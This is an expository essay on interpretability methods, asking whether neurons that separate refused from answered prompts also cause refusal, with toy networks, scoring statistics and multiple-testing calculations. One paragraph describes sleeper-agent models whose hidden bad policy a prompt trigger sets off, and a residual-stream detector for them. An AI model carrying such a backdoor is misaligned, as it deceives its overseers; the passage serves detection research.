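# Do neurons that separate prompts also cause the behaviour?

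## Why separation is taken as evidence, and what a causal claim adds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into word fragments called tokens, represents them as long lists of numbers, and passes these through a stack of layers. The billions of weights that govern each step are learned in training rather than written by hand, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out why it refuses one request and answers another. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

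Researchers often name a set of neurons after a behaviour, such as language neurons, hallucination neurons or refusal neurons. They often identify these neurons by running the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and prompts that do not, then finding neurons whose activations clearly differ between the two groups. Whether these neurons also cause the behaviour varies a good deal from case to case.

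### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds to it twice. First an attention block moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Since the blocks only add, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier blocks added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

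A neuron, in what follows, is one hidden unit of an MLP. In the Llama models and many others each neuron has two sets of reading weights, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls the gate vector and the linear input vector. Write g and u for them, and x for the residual stream after a rescaling step. Neuron j then has the activation

aⱼ(x) = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

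SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a soft switch on the second. The activation is a single number. The block multiplies it by a fixed vector wⱼ, does the same for every other neuron, and adds the total to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) wⱼ

The write vector wⱼ is the same for every prompt, and only the scalar activation that multiplies it varies. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) alters this activation in its neuron experiments to test how the output changes.

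What makes a neuron activate and what it then writes are separate facts, and knowing one can leave you ignorant of the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John at all. (The neuron does this with negative activations, so it adds its write vector reversed. High activation and strong effect are not the same thing either.)

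For some years, researchers largely turned away from single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but interest has recently returned. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matched a verb to its subject. This makes it more important to know what counts as evidence that a given neuron is one of them.

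### The argument from separation

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that cause refusal. She collects harmful requests that the model refuses (the eliciting prompts) and harmless ones that it answers (the control prompts), runs the model on both, and records every neuron's activation. She then ranks the neurons by how much their activations differ between the two groups and calls the highest-ranked ones refusal neurons.

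The same weights and the same prompt always give the same next-token probabilities, so if the model refuses one prompt and answers another, something inside it must have differed. A neuron with equal activations on both prompts wrote the same vector on both, so it cannot have carried the difference. Any neuron that does carry the difference must therefore vary between the groups. The researcher infers the reverse, that a neuron carries the difference because it varies. This does not follow, because two groups of prompts that differ in content will make many neurons vary, and most of them may have nothing to do with refusal.

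The method also takes little compute. One pass over the two groups records every neuron's activations, whereas testing neurons by changing them takes a new run for each, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of components (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). A model with eight billion weights has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Sometimes separation is enough. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad policy that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector by subtracting the average residual stream on one small set of prompts from the average on another, and the resulting direction picked out the triggered cases almost perfectly. Such a detector only has to flag the right cases, so it can work even if that direction plays no part in causing the bad behaviour.

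### Four ways to get a clean separation

Suppose a neuron's activation is high on every refused prompt and near zero on every answered one. This may be because the neuron helps produce the refusal. In that case, its write vector pushes the residual stream in a direction that later layers turn into a higher probability for an opening such as "I can't".

The separation may instead be a by-product. An earlier component detects that the request is harmful and writes this information into the residual stream. Every later neuron with suitable input weights then picks it up, even if the neuron's own output has no effect on the refusal. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing.

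Another possibility is a confound, some difference between the groups other than the behaviour. Harmful requests may be longer than the harmless ones, or they may mention chemicals more often, in which case a neuron for chemical vocabulary would separate the groups very well. A confound doesn't rule out causation, though, because the model's behaviour may depend on it. If a model refuses whenever the word "bomb" appears, then a neuron for that word does cause refusals, and the researcher has only mislabelled it.

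The last explanation is chance. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and a few dozen prompts, some neurons will match the labels by accident. The number that do depends on the score and the number of prompts.

Some of these explanations can be tested without changing the model's activations. New prompts can rule out luck, since a neuron that separated the original prompts by luck will do no better than chance on new ones. Control prompts that match the eliciting ones in length and wording can remove confounds, but only those somebody thought of. Neither check rules out a by-product, because its activation is tied to the behaviour inside the model and will still separate new or well-matched prompts, as would that of a neuron that produces the behaviour. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to change the activation and watch the output.

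### Observing an activation and setting it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain what a causal claim adds. Observation gives p(refusal | a), the probability of refusal among prompts on which the neuron happened to have activation a. Intervention gives p(refusal | do(a = v)), the probability of refusal when the researcher overwrites the activation with a chosen value v during the run, without otherwise interfering in the computation.

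A neuron can separate prompts that the model refuses from those it answers without causing the refusal. Its observed activation depends on the wording of the prompt and the computation in all earlier layers, and any of these could be responsible for the refusal. When a researcher sets the activation instead, its value no longer depends on them, so any change in the output must come through what the neuron writes. If the activation is only a by-product, the model will still refuse after the researcher overwrites it.

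Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of result supports. If activations at a layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, we can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism. They argue that the literature often reports predictive results in causal language. This matters in practice because a probe (a classifier trained to read a label off the activations) can be highly accurate even when steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

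A neuron, or a set of neurons, is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing its contribution weakens the behaviour, and *sufficient* if activating it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score both. Necessity is the share of the model's performance on the behaviour that is lost when the researcher ablates the set, replacing its activations with zero or another reference value. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the set instead. They also call for running both tests on an equal number of randomly chosen components, since damaging any large enough part of a network will have some effect.

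Results on real models are usually partial. A circuit is a group of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. According to the same survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three neurons. A and B both have activation 1 on eliciting prompts and 0 on control prompts. C has activation 1 on every prompt. The behaviour occurs when

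0·A + 2·B + 2·C > 3

The sum is 4 on eliciting prompts, so the behaviour occurs, and 2 on control prompts, so it does not. Ablation here means setting an activation to zero.

| Neuron | Activation, eliciting | Activation, control | Difference in means | Weight | Eliciting prompts, neuron ablated | Control prompts, neuron set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | sum 4, behaviour occurs | sum 2, no behaviour |
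| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | sum 2, no behaviour | sum 4, behaviour occurs |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | sum 2, no behaviour | sum 2, no behaviour (C was already 1) |

Ranking by difference in means puts A and B joint first and C last. Ablation puts B and C joint first and A last.

A and B have the same activation on every prompt. Any statistic computed only from activations and labels must therefore give both the same value, however complex the statistic is and however many prompts are added. A probe could put all its weight on either A or B and classify every prompt correctly.

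Two neurons in a real model are rarely exact copies, so prompts that activate only one of them give some evidence, even without an intervention, about which one causes the behaviour. If a prompt turns A on and leaves B off, and the behaviour doesn't appear, that counts against A. But thousands of other neurons will also have changed on that prompt, and any of them could be why the behaviour is absent. Setting A's activation directly while keeping the prompt fixed avoids this problem.

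C is the opposite case. The behaviour never happens without it, but no comparison of the two groups would pick it out. Some interventions would miss it too. Two common ways to ablate C are to replace its activation with its average over all the prompts or with its value on a control prompt. Both values are 1, so neither replacement changes anything. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a realistic example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to copying activations from one prompt's run into another's. Swapping activations between a prompt that asks which country Angela Merkel leads and one that asks the same about Joe Biden will reveal components that handle Merkel versus Biden, but not whatever determines that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need that equally.

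Steering can also show that C affects the behaviour. Raising C's activation to 2 on control prompts brings the sum to 4, and the behaviour appears. C never takes that value without steering, so a researcher who looked only at natural activations would have had no reason to try it.

A copied activation changes the output only if it differs between the two prompts and the output responds to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) sets out these two requirements for directions in activation space, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A direction that differs between the prompts but has no path to the output is "causally disconnected", like A. A direction that could change the output but does not differ between the prompts is "dormant", like C. Disconnected directions also occur outside toy examples. An MLP usually has far more neurons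 than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' write vectors must cancel out for many combinations of activations, adding nothing to the residual stream.

The toy network also shows that necessity and sufficiency depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Switching on B is sufficient for the behaviour on control prompts only because C is already on. If everything outside B is set to zero, the sum reaches only 2 and the behaviour does not occur. B and C form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an AND gate. We can instead replace C with a neuron D that has the same activation and weight as B, and lower the threshold from 3 to 1. On eliciting prompts the sum is still 4, and ablating either B or D leaves 2, which is enough, so neither neuron is necessary. Each is sufficient, because switching on either one on a control prompt produces the behaviour. This is an OR gate, and a researcher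 who ablates neurons one at a time would conclude that neither B nor D matters.

### Activation change times sensitivity

A short formula covers all of this approximately. Let y be a number that measures the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. If some neurons in a layer change their activations by Δaⱼ, then y changes by roughly

Δy ≈ Σⱼ Δaⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

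The second factor is the sensitivity of the output to neuron j, which is how much y changes per unit of activation. Separation measures only the first factor.

In the toy network, the formula is exact because y is a weighted sum, which is linear. Going from a control prompt to an eliciting one, A contributes 1 × 0, B contributes 1 × 2 and C contributes 0 × 2. The total is 2, which is the gap between the sums of 2 and 4, and all of it comes from B. Ablating the neurons to zero instead lowers C's activation by 1, like the others', so C's contribution is the same size as B's. A neuron's importance therefore depends on whether the researcher is asking what explains the difference between these two prompts or what the behaviour needs in order to happen at all.

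One can read the toy network's sensitivities directly from its weights. In a transformer, the vector that a neuron writes passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output, so the sensitivity depends on the prompt, and researchers compute it as a gradient. Arora and colleagues score each neuron by the product of this gradient and the change in the neuron's activation, measured either against a paired prompt ("The parents" against "The parent") or against zero. They then check the chosen neurons by ablation. The check matters because the product is only a first-order approximation. The gradient gives the slope at the current activation, and the slope may change before the neuron reaches its new value. Kramár and colleagues found two ways the approximation can miss components that do have an effect.

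*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the two kinds of ranking. It studies output dimensions of attention heads rather than MLP neurons, but the same reasoning applies. One score is the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the researchers set a dimension to zero. For the other, they sort the dimension's activations into eight bins and measure how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt belongs to the network group or the ordinary one. The second score doesn't use the model's output probabilities, and the two rankings can differ.

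### Represented information and used information

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, argues that probing should be used only to generate hypotheses about which components have a causal link to a concept. Confirming a hypothesis takes further work, chiefly causal interventions. The review adds that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that the large number of dimensions in a model's activations makes spurious correlations a considerable risk.

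This seems right as a rule for what to believe about A and B, but as a research method it misses C. If researchers use separation to choose candidate neurons and intervene only on those, they never test neurons that affect the behaviour without separating the prompts.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by drawing on neuroscience, which met the same problem decades earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, they distinguish information that a system represents from information that its later computations use. Decoding information shows only that the system represents it. In human vision, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, language models can encode linguistic properties that their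 training task did not require, and a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model's behaviour depends on the property.

The paper's evidence on single units is mixed, as one would expect if separation and effect are independent. In image networks, a unit's selectivity (how specifically it responds to one kind of input) was a poor predictor of its importance for the task. Other researchers, however, changed a network's behaviour by manipulating interpretable units. Hu and colleagues conclude that selectivity and causal contribution are separate questions, and recommend removing or changing the information in question and checking whether the downstream computation changes as predicted.

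Hu and colleagues then distinguish between showing that a component matters and knowing what it does. In their example, briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying the region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Similarly, in a transformer, later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. They therefore ask researchers to state beforehand which operation they think a component performs, and to work out from that which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

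## How separation is scored, and how often it arises by luck

To rank hundreds of thousands of neurons, a researcher has to reduce each neuron's activations on the two groups of prompts to a single number. Several methods do this, and they can produce very different rankings of the same neurons.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the difference in means:

δⱼ = (average of aⱼ on eliciting prompts) − (average of aⱼ on control prompts)

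A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher also has to choose where to measure it. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) use the last token of the prompt in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. Another option is to average over a whole passage, but Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that this makes it hard to tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. Herring and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute value of δ, so a neuron whose activation falls on eliciting prompts counts as much as one whose activation rises.

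We might look at the raw size of δ because it estimates the change in activation, one of the two factors in a neuron's effect on the output, but its units are arbitrary. If we double a neuron's linear input vector u and halve its write vector w, the network computes exactly what it did before, but δ doubles.

Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size in statistics, removes the units by dividing δ by the typical spread within the groups. For groups of equal size,

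d = δ / s, where s = √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the activation on eliciting and control prompts. A small δ can give a large d if the neuron has nearly the same activation on every prompt in a group.

AUROC ignores distances altogether and uses only the order of the activations. Pair every eliciting prompt with every control prompt, and then

AUROC = (pairs where the eliciting prompt has the higher activation + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

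A value of 1 means that some cut-off separates the groups perfectly, with every eliciting prompt above it and every control prompt below, and 0 means the same with the groups swapped. At 0.5, eliciting prompts score higher on the neuron than control prompts no more often than expected by chance.

A probe can combine several neurons. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "eliciting" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to at most k neurons, which makes it a k-sparse probe, and test it on text it was not trained on. Finding the exact best k neurons is computationally hard, so their two new selection methods first keep only the neurons with the largest difference in means. A neuron with a smaller difference is therefore excluded, even if it would have improved the probe.

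Another common method fits a probe to all the neurons at once, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did this with the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. When they resampled the training data, the set of neurons with nonzero weights changed.

Accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of mistake a probe makes, so Gurnee and colleagues also report precision (the share of flagged cases that really have the feature) and recall (the share of cases with the feature that the probe flags). Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French text in general. Other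 scores measure how often a neuron is active on each kind of text, such as each language, but not how strongly it activates.

### Where the scores disagree

Here are four invented neurons, each measured on four eliciting and four control prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single cut-off, which is what a probe on that neuron alone could achieve.

| Neuron | Eliciting prompts | Control prompts | Difference in means | Cohen's d | AUROC | Best cut-off |
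| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.10 | 7.7 | 1 | 100% |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| R | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.06 | 1 | 100% |
| S | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |

Ranking by raw difference puts Q far ahead of P, although P separates the groups perfectly and Q responds to only one prompt. Q's activation is higher on the eliciting prompt in four of its 16 pairs and tied in the other twelve. Each tie counts as half, so Q scores (4 + 6)/16 = 0.625. A neuron that responds to a rare word would show this pattern if the word happened to occur in one of the eliciting prompts.

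R is Q with 1 added to each eliciting activation. This raises AUROC from 0.625 to 1, but Cohen's d barely changes because the one very high activation inflates the spread. So d can also fail to reflect a perfect separation.

Neuron S is active on every eliciting prompt, positively on half and negatively on the other half, and has zero activation on every control prompt. Its difference in means is therefore 0 and its AUROC is at chance, even though its activation separates the two sets. This can happen in real gated models because their neurons can have activations of either sign. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, would be high for S.

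Which score to use depends on the purpose. AUROC suits a detector, where only the order of the activations matters. P's perfect AUROC is little help in guessing what an intervention might do, since the neuron's activation changes by only 0.10 and its write vector may be short. Multiplying δ by the length of the write vector would put neurons on a common scale, at least for how much they add to the residual stream.

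### How many neurons separate by luck

If a researcher sorts 8 eliciting and 8 control prompts by the activation of a neuron that has nothing to do with the label, the eliciting prompts are equally likely to take any 8 of the 16 places. There are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 possible arrangements. Two of them separate the groups perfectly, one with all the eliciting prompts at the top and one with all of them at the bottom. The probability of a perfect separation is therefore 2/12,870, or about 1 in 6,400.

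That is small for one neuron, but Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. If none of its 348,160 neurons had any connection with the label, we would still expect

348,160 × 2/12,870 ≈ 54

of them to separate the prompts perfectly. The number falls quickly as the researcher adds prompts.

| Prompts per group | Possible arrangements | Neurons expected to separate perfectly by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
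| 4 | 70 | 9,947 |
| 6 | 924 | 754 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 54 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.26 |
| 100 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ | effectively 0 |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that if the label is irrelevant to the neuron, every way of assigning the labels to the 16 prompts is equally likely. Prompts written from a template break this assumption. If the eight prompts in each group are four prompts, each in two near-identical wordings, the count is closer to the 9,947 in the first row. The calculation also assumes no ties. A neuron with the same activation on an eliciting and a control prompt can't separate the groups perfectly, so ties bring the number below 54.

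The expected number of lucky neurons is 54 whether or not the neurons are independent, because it is the sum of their individual probabilities. Dependence changes how far the actual count tends to fall from 54. If the neurons were independent, the count would nearly always be between 35 and 75. If they came in groups of a hundred exact copies, there would be a 58 percent chance of no lucky neurons, and otherwise there would be at least a hundred. Real neurons are somewhere in between, so a researcher who finds 200 perfect separators can't rule out luck just because 200 is much more than 54.

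Researchers rarely require perfect separation, and many more neurons meet a looser standard by luck. With 8 prompts per group, 60 of the 12,870 arrangements give an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so about 1,600 of 348,160 unrelated neurons would qualify. Herring and colleagues used 8 prompts per group for most of their tasks, though they used 100 per group for their main refusal benchmark. Even with 100 per group, the luckiest of the 348,160 neurons would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.69. Luck could not produce perfect separation with groups that large, but a "best neuron" with an AUROC of 0.65 would be no better than luck.

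More prompts don't help against a confound. If every eliciting prompt is longer than every control prompt, a neuron that tracks length will have an AUROC of 1 however many prompts there are. Better control prompts do help, but choosing them involves a trade-off, which Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the controls are the names of other people, a neuron for political content in general will also separate the groups, and if the controls are random words, so will a neuron for people.

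### Choosing and scoring on the same prompts

Suppose the researcher picks out the 54 lucky neurons and then reports how well they separate the same 16 prompts. Their AUROC is 1 (after she flips the reversed ones) because she chose them for separating those prompts perfectly. On new prompts, it would average 0.5. Neuroscientists call this method circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines as using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it.

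The mistake is harder to spot when the selection and the test use slightly different comparisons. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a brain region responds equally to conditions A and B. The analyst marks out the region by finding where the response to A exceeds the response to another condition, D, and then compares A with B in the same data. The difference between A and B comes out significant at p < 0.01 because the selection favoured places where noise happened to raise the response to A, and that noise is still there in the comparison with B. The false effect disappears when the analyst uses independent data to mark out the region.

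The same problem is worse for probes. A linear probe on any 15 neurons can almost always classify 16 prompts perfectly, whatever the labels, because it has as many adjustable numbers (15 weights and a threshold) as there are prompts. Restricting the probe to a few neurons leaves fewer numbers to adjust, but choosing the neurons is also a kind of fitting, and there are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to choose five neurons out of 348,160.

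Splitting the data only works if the held-out prompts play no part in choosing the neurons. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter on choosing predictors, gives an example from genetics, where researchers had fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 gene measurements. They chose the genes using all the samples, then tested their classifier by leaving out one sample at a time, and the error was close to zero. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed the data in 2002, testing on samples that had not been used to choose the genes, and the error was no longer near zero.

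Testing on held-out prompts is an effective way to filter out lucky neurons. If the researcher tests the 54 lucky neurons on 8 new eliciting and 8 new control prompts, and requires each neuron to separate the prompts in the same direction as before, each has a 1 in 12,870 chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 54 passes is at most about 1 in 240.

Using data twice is not always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket bans on it, and under the definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, double use invalidates the inference only when the result is not independent of the selection. For example, a researcher may first discard neurons whose activations hardly vary over the 16 prompts, as long as she does not look at the labels. This does not make the remaining neurons more likely to separate the groups by luck, so the probability of 2/12,870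 still holds for each of them.

### Shuffled labels and corrections for many tests

The researcher can estimate the effect of luck without a formula by shuffling the labels "eliciting" and "control" among her prompts, repeating the entire selection, and recording how many neurons pass or how high the best one scores. Repeating this many times shows what results to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Because every shuffle uses the real activations, it preserves the correlations between neurons, which the figure of 54 doesn't account for. The method also takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to run again.

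A correction for multiple tests works on the p-values instead. The best-known is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent. For 348,160 neurons, the threshold becomes about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. But with 8 prompts per group, the smallest p-value that a test based on the order of the activations can give is 2/12,870, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so no neuron could pass, even one with a real connection to the behaviour. The researcher would need at least 14 prompts per group for any neuron to pass.

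She could instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the neurons she selects. If she accepts a rate of 5 percent, she can tolerate 54 neurons that separate the prompts by luck in a list of at least 1,082 perfect separators. Harmful and harmless requests differ in so many ways that a list of that length is quite possible, and most of the neurons on it would then separate the two kinds of prompt for reasons other than luck. The correction doesn't show whether those reasons are refusal, chemistry or length.

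Shuffling labels can control for a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a given state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffle the success labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and success. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so they detect more than position. For refusal, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among prompts of the same length.

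### Control tasks

This kind of control goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Researchers were training probes to read parts of speech from language models with over 97 percent accuracy, but it was unclear whether the models represented parts of speech or the probes had learned the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

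On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags, but it also scored 92.8 percent on the random ones. On a second task, predicting which word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on, such a probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Accuracy and selectivity could also rank ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

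*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its own probing method reached 74.48 percent on them, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other experiments. The objection seems right to me—

the tag depends only on the word, and a model's vectors carry the identity of the word, so the random tags are partly in the representation too. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the real property is absent. Barez and colleagues read it in this more cautious way, as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has used.

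### A dead salmon and random networks

The best-known warning about false positives from running many tests comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) for a difference between the photographs and rest, at p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected by luck, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. No voxels remained significant after correction for multiple tests, even at the looser threshold of 0.25.

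Every major imaging package already included methods for avoiding this. Yet in the full article, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used a correction, and only 9 of 42 at a conference poster session did.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Their equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They collect earlier results in which standard methods nevertheless gave plausible findings on such networks:

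- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output, can look convincing after researchers randomise the weights.
- Probes recover linguistic properties from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features, find apparently interpretable features in random transformers.
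- Some causal methods, which search for a match between a network and a proposed algorithm, can also find one in a random network.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many randomised networks and comparing the scores. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The test uses a hundred random networks, so the real network passes at the 5 percent level only if at most four of them match or beat it.

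They tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with linear probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In a third experiment, they used the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors with which the model starts) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. By the final layers, the random model had fallen to about 38 percent, while the trained model had risen slightly.

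The salmon's active voxels were noise and would not have come back in a second scan, but the probes on random networks succeeded on held-out sentences, so the separation they found was real. A random layer still turns different words into different activations, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" remain distinguishable. Méloux and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the other layers of BERT contain no information about parts of speech. Comparing a trained network with random ones measures what training added. A neuron could separate harmful from harmless prompts on any number of new examples simply because the prompts contain different words, without the model having learned to compute anything about harm.

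Méloux and colleagues attribute all these failures to non-identifiability, which means that the measurements fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Causal methods can have this problem too. In the OR gate described earlier, the network still behaves as before if a researcher ablates everything except B, or everything except D, so "B does it", "D does it" and "both do it" are all consistent with the results. The researcher can't decide between them by collecting more data of the same kind, but can by switching on each neuron separately on a control prompt, because each produces the behaviour on its own.

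Méloux and colleagues do not ask for this rigour in exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher who ranks neurons only to decide which ones to intervene on can tolerate some that rank highly by luck, provided that she then tests them individually or in small groups. But if she ablates the top 0.1 percent of Gemma's neurons (348) all at once and refusals drop, the result shows that something in the set matters, but not which neurons matter and which were included by luck.

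## Grammar neurons in multilingual BERT

Researchers compared separation with causal effect in image networks before they did so in language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others, so the index is a difference in means on a scale from 0 to 1. They then set units to zero and measured the damage. On handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). On small colour photographs, zeroing the more selective units did less damage (a rank correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

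Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that whether a selective unit matters depends on how the damage is measured. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Across units, selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop in overall accuracy but a good predictor of the drop in the worst-hit class. By the same reasoning, a test of a grammar neuron should measure the model's performance on the relevant grammar rather than its general performance.

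### Three rankings of 768 coordinates

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made this comparison for grammar. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT (M-BERT), a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words in about a hundred languages. After each layer, M-BERT represents a word with 768 numbers, which the paper calls neurons. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP. Attention heads and many MLP neurons all write to the same coordinate, so changing a coordinate doesn't show which of them produced its value.

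Antverg and Belinkov used sentences in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish, labelled for 13 grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. Not every language has every attribute, so testing layers 2, 7 and 12 of the model's 12 layers gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the layer's 768 coordinates in three ways.

Two of the rankings come from probes. The linear ranking sorts coordinates by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking uses a probe that assumes the coordinates follow bell curves, and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves it. The third ranking, Probeless, needs no training. It sorts coordinates by the absolute difference in their means between the two labels, summed over all pairs of labels if there are more than two.

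The difference-in-means ranking was fairly stable across languages. At layer 7, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates for grammatical number, whereas two random sets of 100 would share about 13.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

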